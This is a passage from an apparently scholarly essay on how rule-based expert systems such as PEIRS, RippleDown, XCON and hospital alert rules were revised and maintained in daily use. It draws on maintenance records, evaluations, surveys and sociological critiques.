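The Garvan records allow a rough comparison between fixed and renewed rules, which MYCIN's builders could not make. Gaines and Compton divided 43,472 cases from late 1979 to early 1990 into eight equal, successive blocks and used Induct to derive a separate set of rules from each.

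The rules from the first block were wrong on 4.3% of cases in the second block, 10.4% in the fourth and 14.1% in the fifth. On the eighth and last block they were wrong on 12.3%, compared with 3.8% for rules derived from the seventh block. A laboratory that had fixed its rules at the start of the decade would have been making about three times as many errors by the end as one that had recently renewed them.

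Part of the change came from the expert system itself. The results were hardest to predict in 1984, when the hospital changed its procedures as development of GARVAN-ES1 began. A program derived the rules from fresh data each time, so the comparison shows that old rules went out of date, but not that an expert adding exceptions would have kept up.

### PEIRS and the pathologists

That test came with PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, which went into use at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney in about 1990. It added comments to reports on thyroid function, arterial blood gases and other chemical tests. It had about 200 rules when routine use began, more than 950 within nine months, and later about 1,800.

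A programmer set up the data for PEIRS at the beginning. After that, a pathologist wrote all the rules as part of his ordinary work and needed no programming skills. The MYCIN team had not managed this even with TEIRESIAS, but the task was easier for PEIRS because the data arrived in a standard form and a comment on a report did not have to feed into further reasoning.

In *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, Preston, Compton and colleagues explain how the pathologist handled borderline results. A TSH above 6 might count as "high", but this could be misleading if a patient had a TSH of 6.5 and other borderline results. The pathologist could add an exception that used a cutoff of 8 in that situation only, instead of changing the definition of "high" for everyone or attaching a number to express doubt. They also noticed that the pathologist liked to find out why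 the program had made a mistake, though he could correct it without knowing.

PEIRS was seriously limited because a ripple-down tree gives a single conclusion, while a report may need several comments. The pathologist had to write rules for each combination of comments. Much of this work was duplication, which kept PEIRS from being used for some other common groups of tests.

### Several conclusions at once

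Byeong Ho Kang, working with Compton, developed a version without "if not" branches. The program tests every rule at the top level, then the exceptions to each rule that held, and so on at each level below. It reports the conclusion of the last rule that held on each path, so one case can receive several conclusions.

Preston and colleagues demonstrate it with advice about the weather. On a rainy day the program recommends a raincoat. The user thinks shorts and an umbrella would be better, because it is hot and there is little wind. Correcting the program takes three rules. The first is a stopping rule, an exception that withdraws "raincoat" when it is hot and puts nothing in its place. The other two recommend shorts and, when the wind is low, an umbrella.

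A new rule at the top level might apply to any case, so comparing it with one cornerstone case is no longer enough. The program finds a stored case that the rule would wrongly affect and shows it to the expert, who adds a condition to exclude it. That condition usually excludes many other stored cases. The program then shows the expert one of the remaining cases, and they repeat the process until none is left. In early trials, experts usually made the rule precise enough after seeing two or three cases.

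The same mistake can still occur in more than one place. In one of Richards's examples, one rule identifies frogs by their croak and another by their diet of flies. A toad croaks and eats flies, so it satisfies both rules, and both need an exception. In commercial versions, the expert writes the first exception and the software adds the others. This saves time if the rules failed for the same reason, but it also spreads any exception that is too broad.

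In *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, Kang, Preston and Compton tested the method with a simulated expert to avoid taking up a real expert's time. The simulated expert was a set of rules that Induct derived from all the cases in a dataset. It supplied the right conclusion for each case and chose conditions for new rules from the differences between cases. They did this for a chess endgame, tic-tac-toe and the thyroid data, using nine random orders of each dataset and keeping the last quarter of the cases for testing.

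The new version was generally at least as accurate as the old one and needed fewer corrections. Kang and colleagues put every new rule at the top level, which makes the expert's task hardest, but the simulated experts with some skill had to look at an average of no more than about seven stored cases per rule. One that chose conditions at random sometimes needed 19. When the researchers reran cases that the program had already dealt with, it now got some wrong, but far fewer than among new cases, so the stored cases were giving partial protection.

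Kang and colleagues concluded that patching errors one by one is adequate, and that organizing knowledge into a good overall model is often unnecessary. They tested this on only two board games and one set of medical data, which is too little to support such a general conclusion. They also used a simulated expert, which never gets tired, changes its standards or disagrees with a colleague. On the other hand, the simulated expert often found nothing relevant among the differences and had to choose at random, so a good human expert might do better.

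### Sixteen thousand rules

Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company in Sydney, turned the method into a commercial product called LabWizard. By about 2009, according to Richards, 14 laboratories had used it to build about 100 knowledge bases and had processed some 30 million patient reports.

The most detailed record of the product in use is *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2006), by Compton, Peters, Edwards and Lavers. Over 29 months, one laboratory added more than 16,000 rules and used them to interpret 6 million cases. Adding a rule took about 77 seconds, and pathologists edited fewer than 1.5% of the reports. UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules*, a page taken from Compton's website, describes writing rules as a minor extension of the pathologists' normal duties.

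The figures support that description. At 77 seconds each, 16,000 rules take about 340 hours, or 12 hours a month for the whole laboratory. That probably excludes the time spent reading reports and finding errors, but pathologists had to read the reports anyway. Richards adds that the time per rule did not increase as the knowledge bases grew, even to thousands of rules. This is the best evidence so far that people will keep correcting an expert system in daily use, long after its inventors have finished their experiment, if each correction is quick enough.

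The people reporting these results had a financial interest in the product. Glenn Edwards, a pathologist and the lead author of the 1993 paper on PEIRS, was chief executive of Pacific Knowledge Systems by the time Skjei interviewed him for *Promise versus practice of expert systems* (2000). A financial interest is no reason to doubt a count of rules, which the software records, but it could have affected the choice of laboratory and what the company measured.

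Two experts in the same specialty wrote 1,036 and 9,307 rules, a ninefold difference that the difficulty of the subject can't explain. The expert who wrote more may have wanted more detailed comments, written narrower rules that needed more exceptions, or had less patience with wording that was merely acceptable. A low editing rate means that the program's comments satisfied the pathologists who read them, and pathologists can have very different standards.

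### Reports that nobody read

More than 80% of the reports in the 2006 study went out without a pathologist reading them first, so no pathologist could have edited them before they were issued. Suppose a laboratory issues 1,000 reports, and its pathologists read 200 and edit 15. That is 1.5% of all the reports but 7.5% of the ones they read. The error rate among the other 800 could well be lower than 7.5%, because pathologists stop reading a type of report only after seeing the program get it right many times. But the editing rate alone isn't enough to determine the error rate among those 800.

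The laboratories had a sensible procedure for deciding which reports could go out without a pathologist reading them. *Auto-Validation with RippleDown®* (Compton, 2013), which the company published under the product's later name, describes it. The program counts how often pathologists have accepted each kind of comment unchanged. When they are satisfied with the record, they set the percentage of reports with that kind of comment that may go out unread. The program picks the rest at random for a pathologist to check, and the laboratory can change the percentage at any time.

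Random checks are a good way to estimate the error rate in reports that nobody reads, provided enough reports are checked. If 95% of some type of report goes out unread, the pathologists see about 50 in every 1,000. If they find no mistakes in those 50, the error rate could still be nearly 6%. For a common thyroid pattern, the checks soon add up to thousands and the estimate becomes precise, but a rare pattern may produce only a handful of checks in a year.

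Compton's paper covers 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories between April and September 2011. The laboratories used 185 knowledge bases and sent out 85.4% of the reports unread by a pathologist. He calls this rate extremely high compared with other systems, though he notes that laboratories use RippleDown at a later stage than much other checking. The rate measures how often pathologists decided they did not need to read a report. In CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, the head of a Perth laboratory put his own rate at 70 to 95% for various tests and expected it to rise "as we become more confident in the interpretation".

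Experts also disagree about which reports need a second look. Compton cites two evaluations of Valab, an older program that decides whether to release laboratory results. Experts who read the same reports thought that from 75% to 95% of them could go out unchecked. The percentage of reports that a laboratory releases unchecked therefore partly reflects how cautious its pathologists are.

Richards writes that the doctor effectively receives a report reviewed by two experts, one human and one machine. For reports that went out unread, the human expert had only written the rules and approved earlier reports of the same kind. That may be good enough, but it gives the doctor a different assurance than if a pathologist had looked at the patient's results.

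The 2006 study did not measure whether the comments helped patients. Richards mentions an independent survey that found doctors valued them, and points out that laboratories kept adding rules after the company began charging for each use. Both suggest that customers thought the service worthwhile, but do not show that any patient was diagnosed earlier or avoided the wrong treatment.

### Warning about unfamiliar cases

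Pathologists who read a random sample of reports spend most of their time on correct ones. It would be better if the program flagged the cases it was likely to get wrong, which would also help people decide which cases to trust it on. Compton and colleagues tried to build such a warning into a ripple-down tree.

For each path through the rules, the program records the values from earlier patients for every item of data, including items that no rule mentions. If a new patient has a value outside that record, the program gives its conclusion with a warning. If the expert accepts the conclusion, the program adds the new value to the record.

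An earlier trial, in which a human expert built 600 rules by hand, had been promising. The program flagged every case it got wrong, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases. Compton and colleagues then presented 21,822 thyroid cases to a simulated expert, starting with no rules. They used GARVAN-ES1's conclusion as the correct answer for each case.

The program flagged 92% of its errors when the simulated expert corrected every error. In normal use an expert would look only at flagged cases, so the tree would not be corrected after an unflagged error. When the researchers allowed corrections only after a warning, the share of errors flagged fell to 86%. The program was wrong on 2.8% of cases overall, so about 0.4% of cases had an error with no warning. It also gave false warnings on about 15% of cases.

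An expert would thus have had to read just 17 or 18% of the reports. But only about one warning in seven would have pointed to a real error. People who see mostly false warnings may stop reading them carefully, as often happens with alerts in hospital record systems, and a test with a simulated expert can't show whether they would.

Compton and colleagues examined 47 errors that the program had missed even when the simulated expert corrected everything. Nearly all involved patients whose results were almost normal. Several slightly raised values together can change the diagnosis even though one alone doesn't matter, but the program checked each value separately, and each had appeared in earlier cases. The same weakness made the method worse at tic-tac-toe, where it missed 28% of errors, because a cross in one corner means little without the rest of the board.

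Many of the false warnings were easy to dismiss. A high TSH is a sign of an underactive thyroid, so having the highest TSH so far is no reason to doubt that a patient has the condition. The researchers suggested a second set of ripple-down rules in which experts could record such exceptions, but they had not tested it.

### Ripple-down rules in 2025 and 2026

Laboratories still use RippleDown. Pacific Knowledge Systems became Beamtree in 2021. The medical company Abbott sells AlinIQ Clinical Decision Support, which runs on RippleDown. *Implementation of a Laboratory-Integrated Clinical Decision Support System for CKD Screening* (Tortosa-Carreres, Acevedo-Galvis and colleagues, 2026) describes its use to screen for chronic kidney disease at La Fe hospital in València, Spain.

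The rules apply when a family doctor orders tests for a patient who has diabetes or high blood pressure, or is aged 60 to 80. They add the kidney tests that doctors often leave out, compare the results with earlier ones and put each patient into one of three groups. In four months the system processed 10,733 requests, of which 10,414 had enough data to classify. It recommended no action for 83.2% of these, monitoring by the family doctor for 15.3%, and referral to a kidney specialist for 1.6% (162 patients).

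The researchers looked at 82 referred patients with rising levels of protein in their urine, an early sign of kidney damage. Nobody had measured urine protein in 32 of them for at least two years, although 25 of the 32 had had blood tests through their family doctor in that time. The study had no control group and did not follow patients to find out whether referral helped them.

The team took most of its criteria from international guidelines and a Spanish consensus document, adapted them to the laboratory and set them before the system started work, so this is also not a study of case-by-case correction. Fixing criteria in advance is a reasonable way to run a screening program, where patients with the same results should get the same advice. A laboratory can therefore buy software designed for continual revision and use it to apply a fixed protocol.

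It is less clear how far the method can spread beyond laboratories. The review *Beyond Black-Box AI* (Kang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that future systems for dementia care include rules that clinicians can correct themselves, and cites PEIRS as an example. Byeong Ho Kang is one of the review's authors. The review also acknowledges that PEIRS succeeded only in a few well-defined fields based on measurements, such as laboratory tests, and that medical rules remain difficult to keep up to date. The method has some uses outside medicine. Richards reports that a company supplying Tesco's online grocery business used ripple-down rules to create hundreds of thousands of rules about products.

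Rules are easier to correct case by case in a pathology laboratory than in a memory clinic. Laboratory data are mostly numbers in a fixed format, the same patterns recur thousands of times, and the expert who reads a report can tell within a minute whether the comment is wrong. A doctor who suspects early dementia may have to wait years to find out whether the program's advice was right, and by then no one is looking at the case that should have prompted a correction.

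## Maintenance records of large systems in daily use

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer in Massachusetts, used an expert system to check orders for its VAX computers. The system was first called R1 and later XCON, and DEC kept revising it throughout the 1980s. DEC had a strong reason to notice the system's mistakes, because customers paid for a computer after it started working, and an order with a missing part delayed both the machine and the payment.

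Customers chose from thousands of parts, and some orders left out essential ones or combined parts that did not work together. A group led by John McDermott at Carnegie-Mellon University had written XCON, which worked out what to add or replace. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes how the program then drew diagrams of the 90 or so components in a typical machine.

DEC had already tried three times to automate this job with conventional programs. Bobrow and colleagues blame the failures partly on the way people wrote those programs, which made it hard to see how the pieces interacted or to add new knowledge. This is the closest thing in XCON's history to a comparison between revisable rules and ordinary code, but it is a loose one because the fourth attempt also had different people, who may have learned from the first three.

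### From 750 rules to 6,200

XCON had about 750 rules when Carnegie-Mellon delivered it in 1980. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* puts the number at about 1,000 a year or so later and 2,500 by about 1983. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had reached 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, which works out to some 3,100 a year, or about 12 every working day.

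Bobrow and colleagues give the purposes of the first 2,500 or so rules that DEC and Carnegie-Mellon added:

| Purpose of the new rules | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Major refinements to what XCON knew | just under 40% | 1,000 |
| Minor refinements to improve its output | 10% | 250 |
| New kinds of computer | 35% | 875 |
| New tasks, such as laying out cables | 15% | 375 |

New kinds of computer account for only about a third of XCON's growth. Half of the new rules, about 1,250, refined its existing knowledge, and the program had started with only 750 rules. So XCON would probably have more than doubled in size even if DEC had stopped introducing computers in 1980.

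Menzies cites Paul Compton's similar experience with an expert system that always needed one more important change, and argues that a knowledge base may never stop changing even when its subject stays the same. XCON's growth also fits Buchanan's claim that experts can rarely state a complete set of rules at one sitting. That growth implies that DEC relied every day on a program that still lacked much of the knowledge it needed.

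Bobrow and colleagues report that DEC almost canceled R1 three times because the words "expert system" had led people to expect an instant expert, and the prototype kept making mistakes. They thought that expectation was as unreasonable as expecting a new employee to know everything on the first day. But the managers who wanted to cancel R1 had a point, since nobody in 1980 could have told them how many more rules it would need.

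### The people who kept XCON running

DEC found that Carnegie-Mellon's program, XCON, needed maintenance after installation. It set up a group to do this, but most members were engineers with no special training in artificial intelligence, and none knew OPS4, the language in which the university had written the rules. Polit, who worked at DEC, says the group needed about a year and a great deal of help from the university before it could take over.

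The same thing happened with XSEL, a second expert system that helped sales staff put orders together before passing them to XCON. XCON's maintainers had no time to look after it, so DEC had to train more people. It then set up a formal program with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship in building expert systems, so a new maintainer needed about a year of preparation. DEC had to train new knowledge engineers, although MYCIN's builders had hoped to need fewer of them.

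The maintainers also needed a way to deal with error reports. They sorted each one into one of five categories:

1. The database described a part incorrectly.
2. A rule about configuring computers was wrong.
3. A rule was missing.
4. Someone had made a mistake in entering the order.
5. The person reporting the problem was confused, and XCON had made no mistake.

DEC assigned a person to each category except the last. That person found the right information and changed the system, which might mean redesigning a whole set of rules, correcting the database or rewriting the instructions for entering orders. Several of these repairs did not change the rules, so a company that had funded only a rule editor would have had no good way to make them.

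Bobrow and colleagues estimate that turning the prototype into the product took more than 50 person-years, during which XCON grew from about 700 rules to 3,500. That is about 56 additional rules per person-year, or roughly one a week. The pathologists who used LabWizard needed about 77 seconds per rule. The comparison is unfair to DEC, because its 50 person-years also included rewriting old rules, testing, and building a faster version of the inference engine. An XCON rule also had to work as one step in a long sequence, whereas a laboratory comment usually stands alone. But the gap is so large that it would be unwise to use experience with one kind of expert system to estimate the effort of revising the other.

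Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and Bobrow and colleagues agreed that XCON's maintenance costs were high. DEC could afford them because XCON saved it so much money. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON configured almost every DEC computer and saved the company $25 million a year. If each maintainer had cost $100,000 a year (an invented figure), those savings would have paid for 250 of them. A hospital department or a small firm with equally changeable rules might need nearly as many maintainers per rule but would have far smaller savings to pay for them.

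### Why changes to XCON became hard to predict

XCON performed well enough in 1987, but Soloway and his colleagues reported that it was becoming harder to change. This was partly because the order of its rules mattered, whereas in MYCIN it mattered little. Each XCON rule took a step in building a computer, such as putting a module in a slot. A rule applied when the half-finished design had certain features, and the change it made determined which rules could apply next.

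Often several rules matched the design at once, and the inference engine had to choose one. One of its tie-breaks favored the rule with more conditions, on the assumption that a more specific rule knew better. Two invented rules illustrate the trouble this can cause:

    Rule A   IF    the next module has no slot yet
             THEN  put it in the next free slot

    Rule B   IF    the next module has no slot yet
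             AND   it is a disk controller
             THEN  put it in the first slot

Rule B has more conditions than Rule A, so it runs first and disk controllers end up in the right place. Suppose Rule A sometimes overloads a power supply, and a maintainer adds the conditions that the box has spare power and that its cover is off. Rule A now has more conditions than Rule B, so it runs first and puts the next disk controller in the wrong slot.

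The maintainer has narrowed Rule A, which sounds safe, and has not touched the rule about disk controllers. A checker that looks for contradictions might list the two rules as a possible conflict, but it would have done so before the change too. The fault comes from an unwritten order of priority. The person who wrote Rule B might remember that order in a program with a few hundred rules, but probably no one will when there are 6,200 rules and most of the staff have joined since.

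Some large changes went well. The Carnegie-Mellon team once extended R1 to handle special requests from customers, which had to override its ordinary rules and could affect almost any part of a design. The team considered redesigning the program but found that adding a fairly small number of rules was enough. The work a change took therefore depended less on its importance than on whether someone could find a general way to express it.

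### Writing the order into the rules

DEC responded with a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's implicit made explicit", and began rewriting XCON in it. RIME divided the job of configuring a computer into smaller tasks and gave each rule a stated role within its task. A rule might propose a step, reject one, choose between the steps that remained, or carry out the chosen step.

In the example above, one rule would propose the next free slot and another would propose the first slot for a disk controller. A third would give the disk controller proposal priority. Adding conditions to the first rule would no longer change which proposal won, because a separate rule would set the priority, and a maintainer could read that rule and disagree with it. Davis's meta-rule had done something similar for the order of rules in MYCIN.

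Dividing the rules among tasks also allowed maintainers to specialize. DEC's products had become too complicated for one person to know them all, and with RIME someone who understood disk drives could maintain the rules about them. This helps only if the boundaries between the tasks are in the right places. A change to the power supply, for example, may affect nearly every task.

How much RIME improved maintenance is harder to judge. Soloway and colleagues assessed its potential while DEC was still writing the new version, so they could examine how the rules were organized but could not compare years of maintenance before and after. RIME could make each change easier to place and its effects easier to foresee, but it could not reduce the number of changes that DEC's products required.

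The new structure also needed maintenance. Menzies calls this the recursive maintenance problem, because a tool for maintaining a knowledge base also contains knowledge, which can be wrong or go out of date. RIME's division into tasks reflected how DEC built computers in the mid-1980s. If DEC had started building machines in different steps, RIME's maintainers would have had to revise the structure as well as the rules.

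DEC kept maintaining XCON, one of its configuration systems. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective by members of the company's team, covers a decade of designing and building these systems. XCON is therefore good evidence that people will keep revising a large rule base for years after its inventors hand it over, when the owner can see what errors cost and pays trained staff to correct them.

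### A hundred rules in seven years

Most organizations do not have XCON's staff or its rate of change. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, describe a much smaller set of rules, for finding faults in heating and cooling equipment. The rules came from Smarter Buildings, an IBM initiative that began in 2011. A simple one applies to the air conditioners in computer rooms:

    IF    the unit is running
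    AND   the air returning to it is at most 3°F warmer
          than the air it supplies
    THEN  report a fault

A working air conditioner in a hot room should blow out air much cooler than the air it takes in. If the two temperatures are nearly the same, it may not be cooling.

The initiative started with 18 rules for three kinds of equipment. Over seven years and 11 major updates, it grew to 118 active rules for 16 kinds. Ten people contributed. A reliability engineer developed the rules, a system administrator coded them, and a committee of two to eight people met every two weeks to discuss the logic. The team monitored energy savings for six months at a time and used the results to refine the rules.

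Coding a new rule took about 30 minutes, but testing it, documenting it and writing advice for technicians on possible causes took considerably longer. The 100 additional rules would have taken about 50 hours to code, so better software for editing rules would have saved the team very little time. If the committee kept to its schedule for all seven years, it met about 180 times, nearly twice for each additional rule.

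Eleven updates in seven years is about one every eight months. That pace suited the subject, because a building's air handlers last for many years and a fault usually wastes energy before it endangers anyone. A team can therefore save up its changes for the next update. This is close to the fixed release dates suggested earlier for a welfare office.

The record gives the number of active rules but not how many the team withdrew or rewrote. De Silva and colleagues report the program's targets, which were to cut energy use by 5 to 15% and maintenance hours by 30%, but they do not compare the buildings with similar ones that lacked the rules. Their main purpose was to test whether language models could recommend repairs, and they included the history to explain where their data came from.

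Language models may keep recommending the same action after a rule's conditions are revised. A fault rule identifies a problem but not what to do about it, so De Silva and colleagues gave 29 language models the conditions of a rule and asked them to choose the right action from a list. The best model averaged 73.6%. The researchers then reversed the comparisons in each rule, so that "greater than" became "less than", and added "None of the above" as an answer. The original action no longer followed from the conditions, but the leading model still chose it 63% of the time.

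If a company connects such a model to its fault rules and an engineer later corrects a reversed comparison in one of them, the alarm will then go off in the right situations, but the model may keep giving technicians the advice that went with the old rule. Newer models may do better, but the company would still have to retest the model's advice after each change to a rule, even though nobody had changed the model.

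### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Hospitals use similar rules to warn doctors. For example, an electronic record system might remind a doctor when a patient who takes a certain drug has not had a certain test for a year. Adam Wright and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions*, investigated four such rules or groups of rules that had gone wrong at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

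One alert reminded doctors to check the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The rule identified the drug by an internal code. In 2009 someone changed the code in another system, and nobody updated the rule. New prescriptions carried the new code, so the rule did not match them. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code on their records, so their doctors still saw the reminder. The number of reminders fell gradually as those patients stopped taking the drug. The fault was discovered in 2013, when the reminder failed to appear during a demonstration of the record system.

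The rule was medically correct the whole time. A perfect version record would have shown that nobody had changed it, and an expert who reread it would have approved it. A rule in a fixed system can therefore stop working because something around it changes. DEC's maintainers allowed for this by putting errors in the parts database in a separate category.

The other malfunctions had different causes:

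- An alert about testing children for lead stopped working after someone accidentally edited the rule.
- An upgrade to the record software set off many unnecessary alerts.
- A fault in an outside system for classifying drugs led an alert to suggest aspirin or similar drugs for patients who were already taking one.

Revising the rules caused one of the four failures, and changes outside the rules caused the other three. Four cases from one hospital are too few to establish how common each cause is. Wright and colleagues also ran a preliminary survey of chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' computer systems. Of those who answered, 93% had seen at least one malfunction, and two-thirds saw them at least once a year. Officers with a malfunction to report may have been more willing to answer.

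Doctors complain about alerts that appear when they should not, but when an alert fails to appear, they see the same screen as when the patient needs nothing. A doctor who never receives a reminder about a thyroid test has no reason to report a fault. DEC could rely on its customers to find errors because they could see that a cable was missing, but hospitals cannot rely on users to find missing alerts.

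A hospital can test the reminder every night on an invented patient who takes amiodarone and has had no thyroid test, but the test has to start with a new prescription, entered the way a doctor would enter it. If the test relied on a patient record created before 2009, the record would contain the old drug code, and the test would keep passing for as long as the fault lasted. Stored cases have the same weakness in any expert system that gets its data from other programs, because they preserve the data as it was when someone stored them.

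Counting how often each alert appears would also help, though a slow decline is easy to miss unless someone compares the figures over months or years. So would making the rules treat missing data as a possible fault. One of the building rules, which covers air handlers, can be triggered when a temperature sensor stops reporting. The amiodarone rule had no such condition and treated a patient with an unknown code as one who did not take the drug.

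### Why companies stopped using their systems

XCON and the building rules had owners who paid to keep them up to date. Grandon Gill (1995), in *Early Expert Systems*, used a telephone survey to find out what had happened to nearly 100 commercial expert systems that companies had built in the early and mid-1980s. Between 1987 and 1992, most of them fell into disuse or their owners abandoned them. About a third continued to thrive.

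It would be easy to conclude that the cost of maintenance had killed the rest, but Gill's findings are more complicated. Most of the systems that disappeared had not failed technically or economically. He attributed the losses mainly to four problems of management:

- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep the people who had developed it.
- The company had trouble moving from development to maintenance.
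- The company's priorities changed.

The second and third problems concern revision directly and are separate from high running costs. A company willing to pay for maintenance may still lose the only two employees who understand the rules. DEC addressed this risk with its training program and its year of help from Carnegie-Mellon, which a company with one small expert system could hardly copy.

An organization may stop using an expert system because its priorities have changed, even if people could revise the rules. If a bank stops offering a certain kind of loan, it no longer needs a system that assesses applications for it, however well someone has maintained the rules. A system can also lose its budget when the manager who championed it leaves. Abandoning a system for either reason is not evidence against revisable rules.

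The causes can also be hard to separate. If a system's champion leaves, the new manager cuts the maintenance budget, the rules go out of date and the users lose patience, one survey respondent might blame the users, another the budget and a third a change of priorities, and all three would be right. Gill's results are therefore better evidence that most early systems did not last than of how many a bigger maintenance budget would have saved.

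Maintenance seems to have kept people from adopting expert systems in law. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, observed that legislatures amend and repeal laws at unpredictable intervals, and thought that the difficulty of keeping up had limited the practical use of legal systems. DEC's maintainers also worked to a timetable set by other people, but those people worked for the same company and wanted XCON to be ready for their new computers, whereas a legislature has no such interest in whether a program is ready for a new law.

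Gill's survey leaves out systems that nobody adopted and prototypes that companies abandoned before putting them to use. Published accounts are also skewed toward successes, because a company has little reason to describe an expert system it gave up on, and the staff who could describe it may have left. DEC's employees and their university partners wrote much of what we know about XCON.

It is often unclear how much good even the surviving systems did. Sviokla (1989), in *A Field-Based Investigation into the Effect of Expert System Use*, noted that few of the many reports on such systems evaluated how commercial ones affected the performance of the organizations using them. *Managing expert systems*, a guide based on the experience of a large multinational company, similarly describes the impact of expert systems on the workplace as largely unexplored.

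DEC's $25 million saving is measured against a hypothetical DEC without XCON, which might have hired more technical editors or sold simpler computers that needed less checking. The figure also covers the value of the whole program, not the value of revising it. One way to estimate the value of the revisions would be to run the 1980 rules on 1986 orders for computers that DEC already sold in 1980, and count how many more mistakes they made than the 1986 rules. The test would exclude newer computers because the 1980 rules were certain to fail on them.

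## Surveys and workplace studies of experts and users

Maintenance records show what people did to a system's rules, but little about what experts and users wanted from them. Before they had any data, MYCIN's builders firmly assumed that doctors would not ask a program for advice if they had to treat it as an "unexaminable source of expertise" (*Major Lessons from This Work*). Doctors consult a colleague partly to understand the current patient and partly to learn something for later patients, and a program that only named a drug would help with neither. The builders also considered the law, since a doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding the alternatives may be negligent.

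### What doctors asked for

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about programs that give medical advice. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 doctors on Stanford's medical faculty and in nearby affiliated practices, 41% of whom replied.

One part of the questionnaire listed 15 demands that a doctor might make of such a program. Ratings ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are ten of the 15:

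| Rank | The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | explain its decisions to doctors | 1.42 |
| 2 | be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| 3 | show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| 4 | make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| 5 | learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 |
| 9 | take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| 10 | respond to voice and not require typing | 0.26 |
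| 13 | never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| 14 | never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| 15 | become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Doctors rated explanation highest among their demands, as the builders had expected. (The article's text ranks a program's ability to understand and update its own knowledge second, but its figures put availability there.) *Major Lessons from This Work* treats the survey as confirmation that doctors will not accept a program without explanations. The answers do not establish this, because doctors rated each demand separately and did not have to choose between an accurate program that could not explain itself and a less accurate one that could.

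The ratings for freedom from error fell between "not sure" and "somewhat disagree". Opinions varied widely, and some doctors must have wanted a program that never made mistakes. On average, though, they were willing to use a fallible program, and Teach and Shortliffe recommended that builders offer one.

The survey covers revision in less detail. The fifth demand concerns a program that learns by itself, and none of the statements is about whether people should be able to inspect and correct its rules. In another part of the questionnaire, doctors mildly doubted that such programs would depend on knowledge that was hard to keep up to date. DEC's maintainers, however, made 3,100 rule changes a year, which suggests that the doctors underestimated the difficulty.

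Half of the people who took the course filled in the questionnaire again afterward. Their average demand rating had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of the demands stayed the same. Most had favored computers in medicine from the start, and learning how the programs worked seems to have made them more demanding but no more willing to accept the technology.

Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to expect very different results from a national survey, but they were more cautious in a footnote because nearly everyone they asked had academic ties. Doctors in private practice, for whom researchers were designing many of these programs, expected less benefit from them than academic doctors did.

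The best reason not to treat the doctors' answers as a forecast is that they ranked effort and typing low. MYCIN could explain much of its reasoning, which was the doctors' first demand, but its builders gave typing as one reason why few doctors would want to use it. A doctor can easily say on a form that a little typing doesn't matter, but may feel differently after the fortieth question with a patient waiting.

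### What knowledge engineers left out

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did long fieldwork among the people who built expert systems. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she reported that they used the word "work" for solving problems and writing programs, but not for much of the talking and organizing that filled their days.

She thought they studied experts in the same selective way. They tended to treat knowledge as something explicit that an interviewer could extract from one expert's head. They paid less attention to what experts did without mentioning it, or to what experts relied on other people for.

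Suppose a knowledge engineer interviews a specialist about blood infections. The specialist explains how she interprets a laboratory report but doesn't mention that she phones the laboratory when a result looks odd, because she doesn't think of that as part of diagnosis. The engineer then writes rules that accept every report at face value.

Builders knew that an expert system could do well on familiar cases but fail abruptly on cases just outside them. They called this the knowledge cliff and considered it a technical problem. Forsythe thought the builders' assumptions about knowledge were partly to blame.

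MYCIN's builders provide some support for her view. When people asked why they had not published the rules for doctors and students to read, the builders answered that this would not be a service. The rules left out many medical causes and relied on a diagnostic strategy that nobody had written down.

MYCIN's rules also did not distinguish between kinds of knowledge. "All E. coli are gram-negative rods" is a definition. If left-handed people at one hospital happened to catch E. coli more often, that would be a chance association. Both could appear as ordinary rules, although someone revising them years later should keep the definition and be ready to drop the association.

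In the student essay *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Roy partly defends the engineers. Any scheme for representing knowledge requires decisions about what exists and how to reason about it, and these decisions limit what anyone can express. If Roy is right, watching experts work will not be enough, because the engineer may have no way to write down what she sees. To find out which explanation accounts for more failures, researchers could build two systems for the same task, one from interviews and one from observation, and compare their mistakes.

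Correcting rules case by case avoids some of the difficulty. The specialist who forgot to mention the phone call may remember it when the program accepts a report she would have questioned, but only if she sees that case.

### Errors that more rules cannot repair

Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, restates a more radical criticism. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, argues that some of what experts know could never go into a list of rules:

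1. People get most of their knowledge from the groups in which they grow up and work. Much of it is tacit, meaning that they use it without being able to state it fully.
2. This includes knowing how to apply a rule in a new situation and when it is legitimate to break one.
3. The builders of expert systems asked experts for rules, so they described a group's practices from the outside.
4. Their programs follow the rules mechanically, and the people using them have to supply the missing judgment.

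MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children, because the drug damages their teeth. A doctor should break the rule if a six-year-old patient will die without the drug. Someone could add an exception for life-threatening infections that no other drug will treat, but doctors would still have to decide whether an infection that kills one child in fifty is life-threatening, and whether another drug is available if a hospital two hours away has it. More rules could cover these cases, but they would contain further terms that someone has to interpret. In Collins's view, a builder can repair any particular mistake this way but will never supply the general judgment that would have prevented it.

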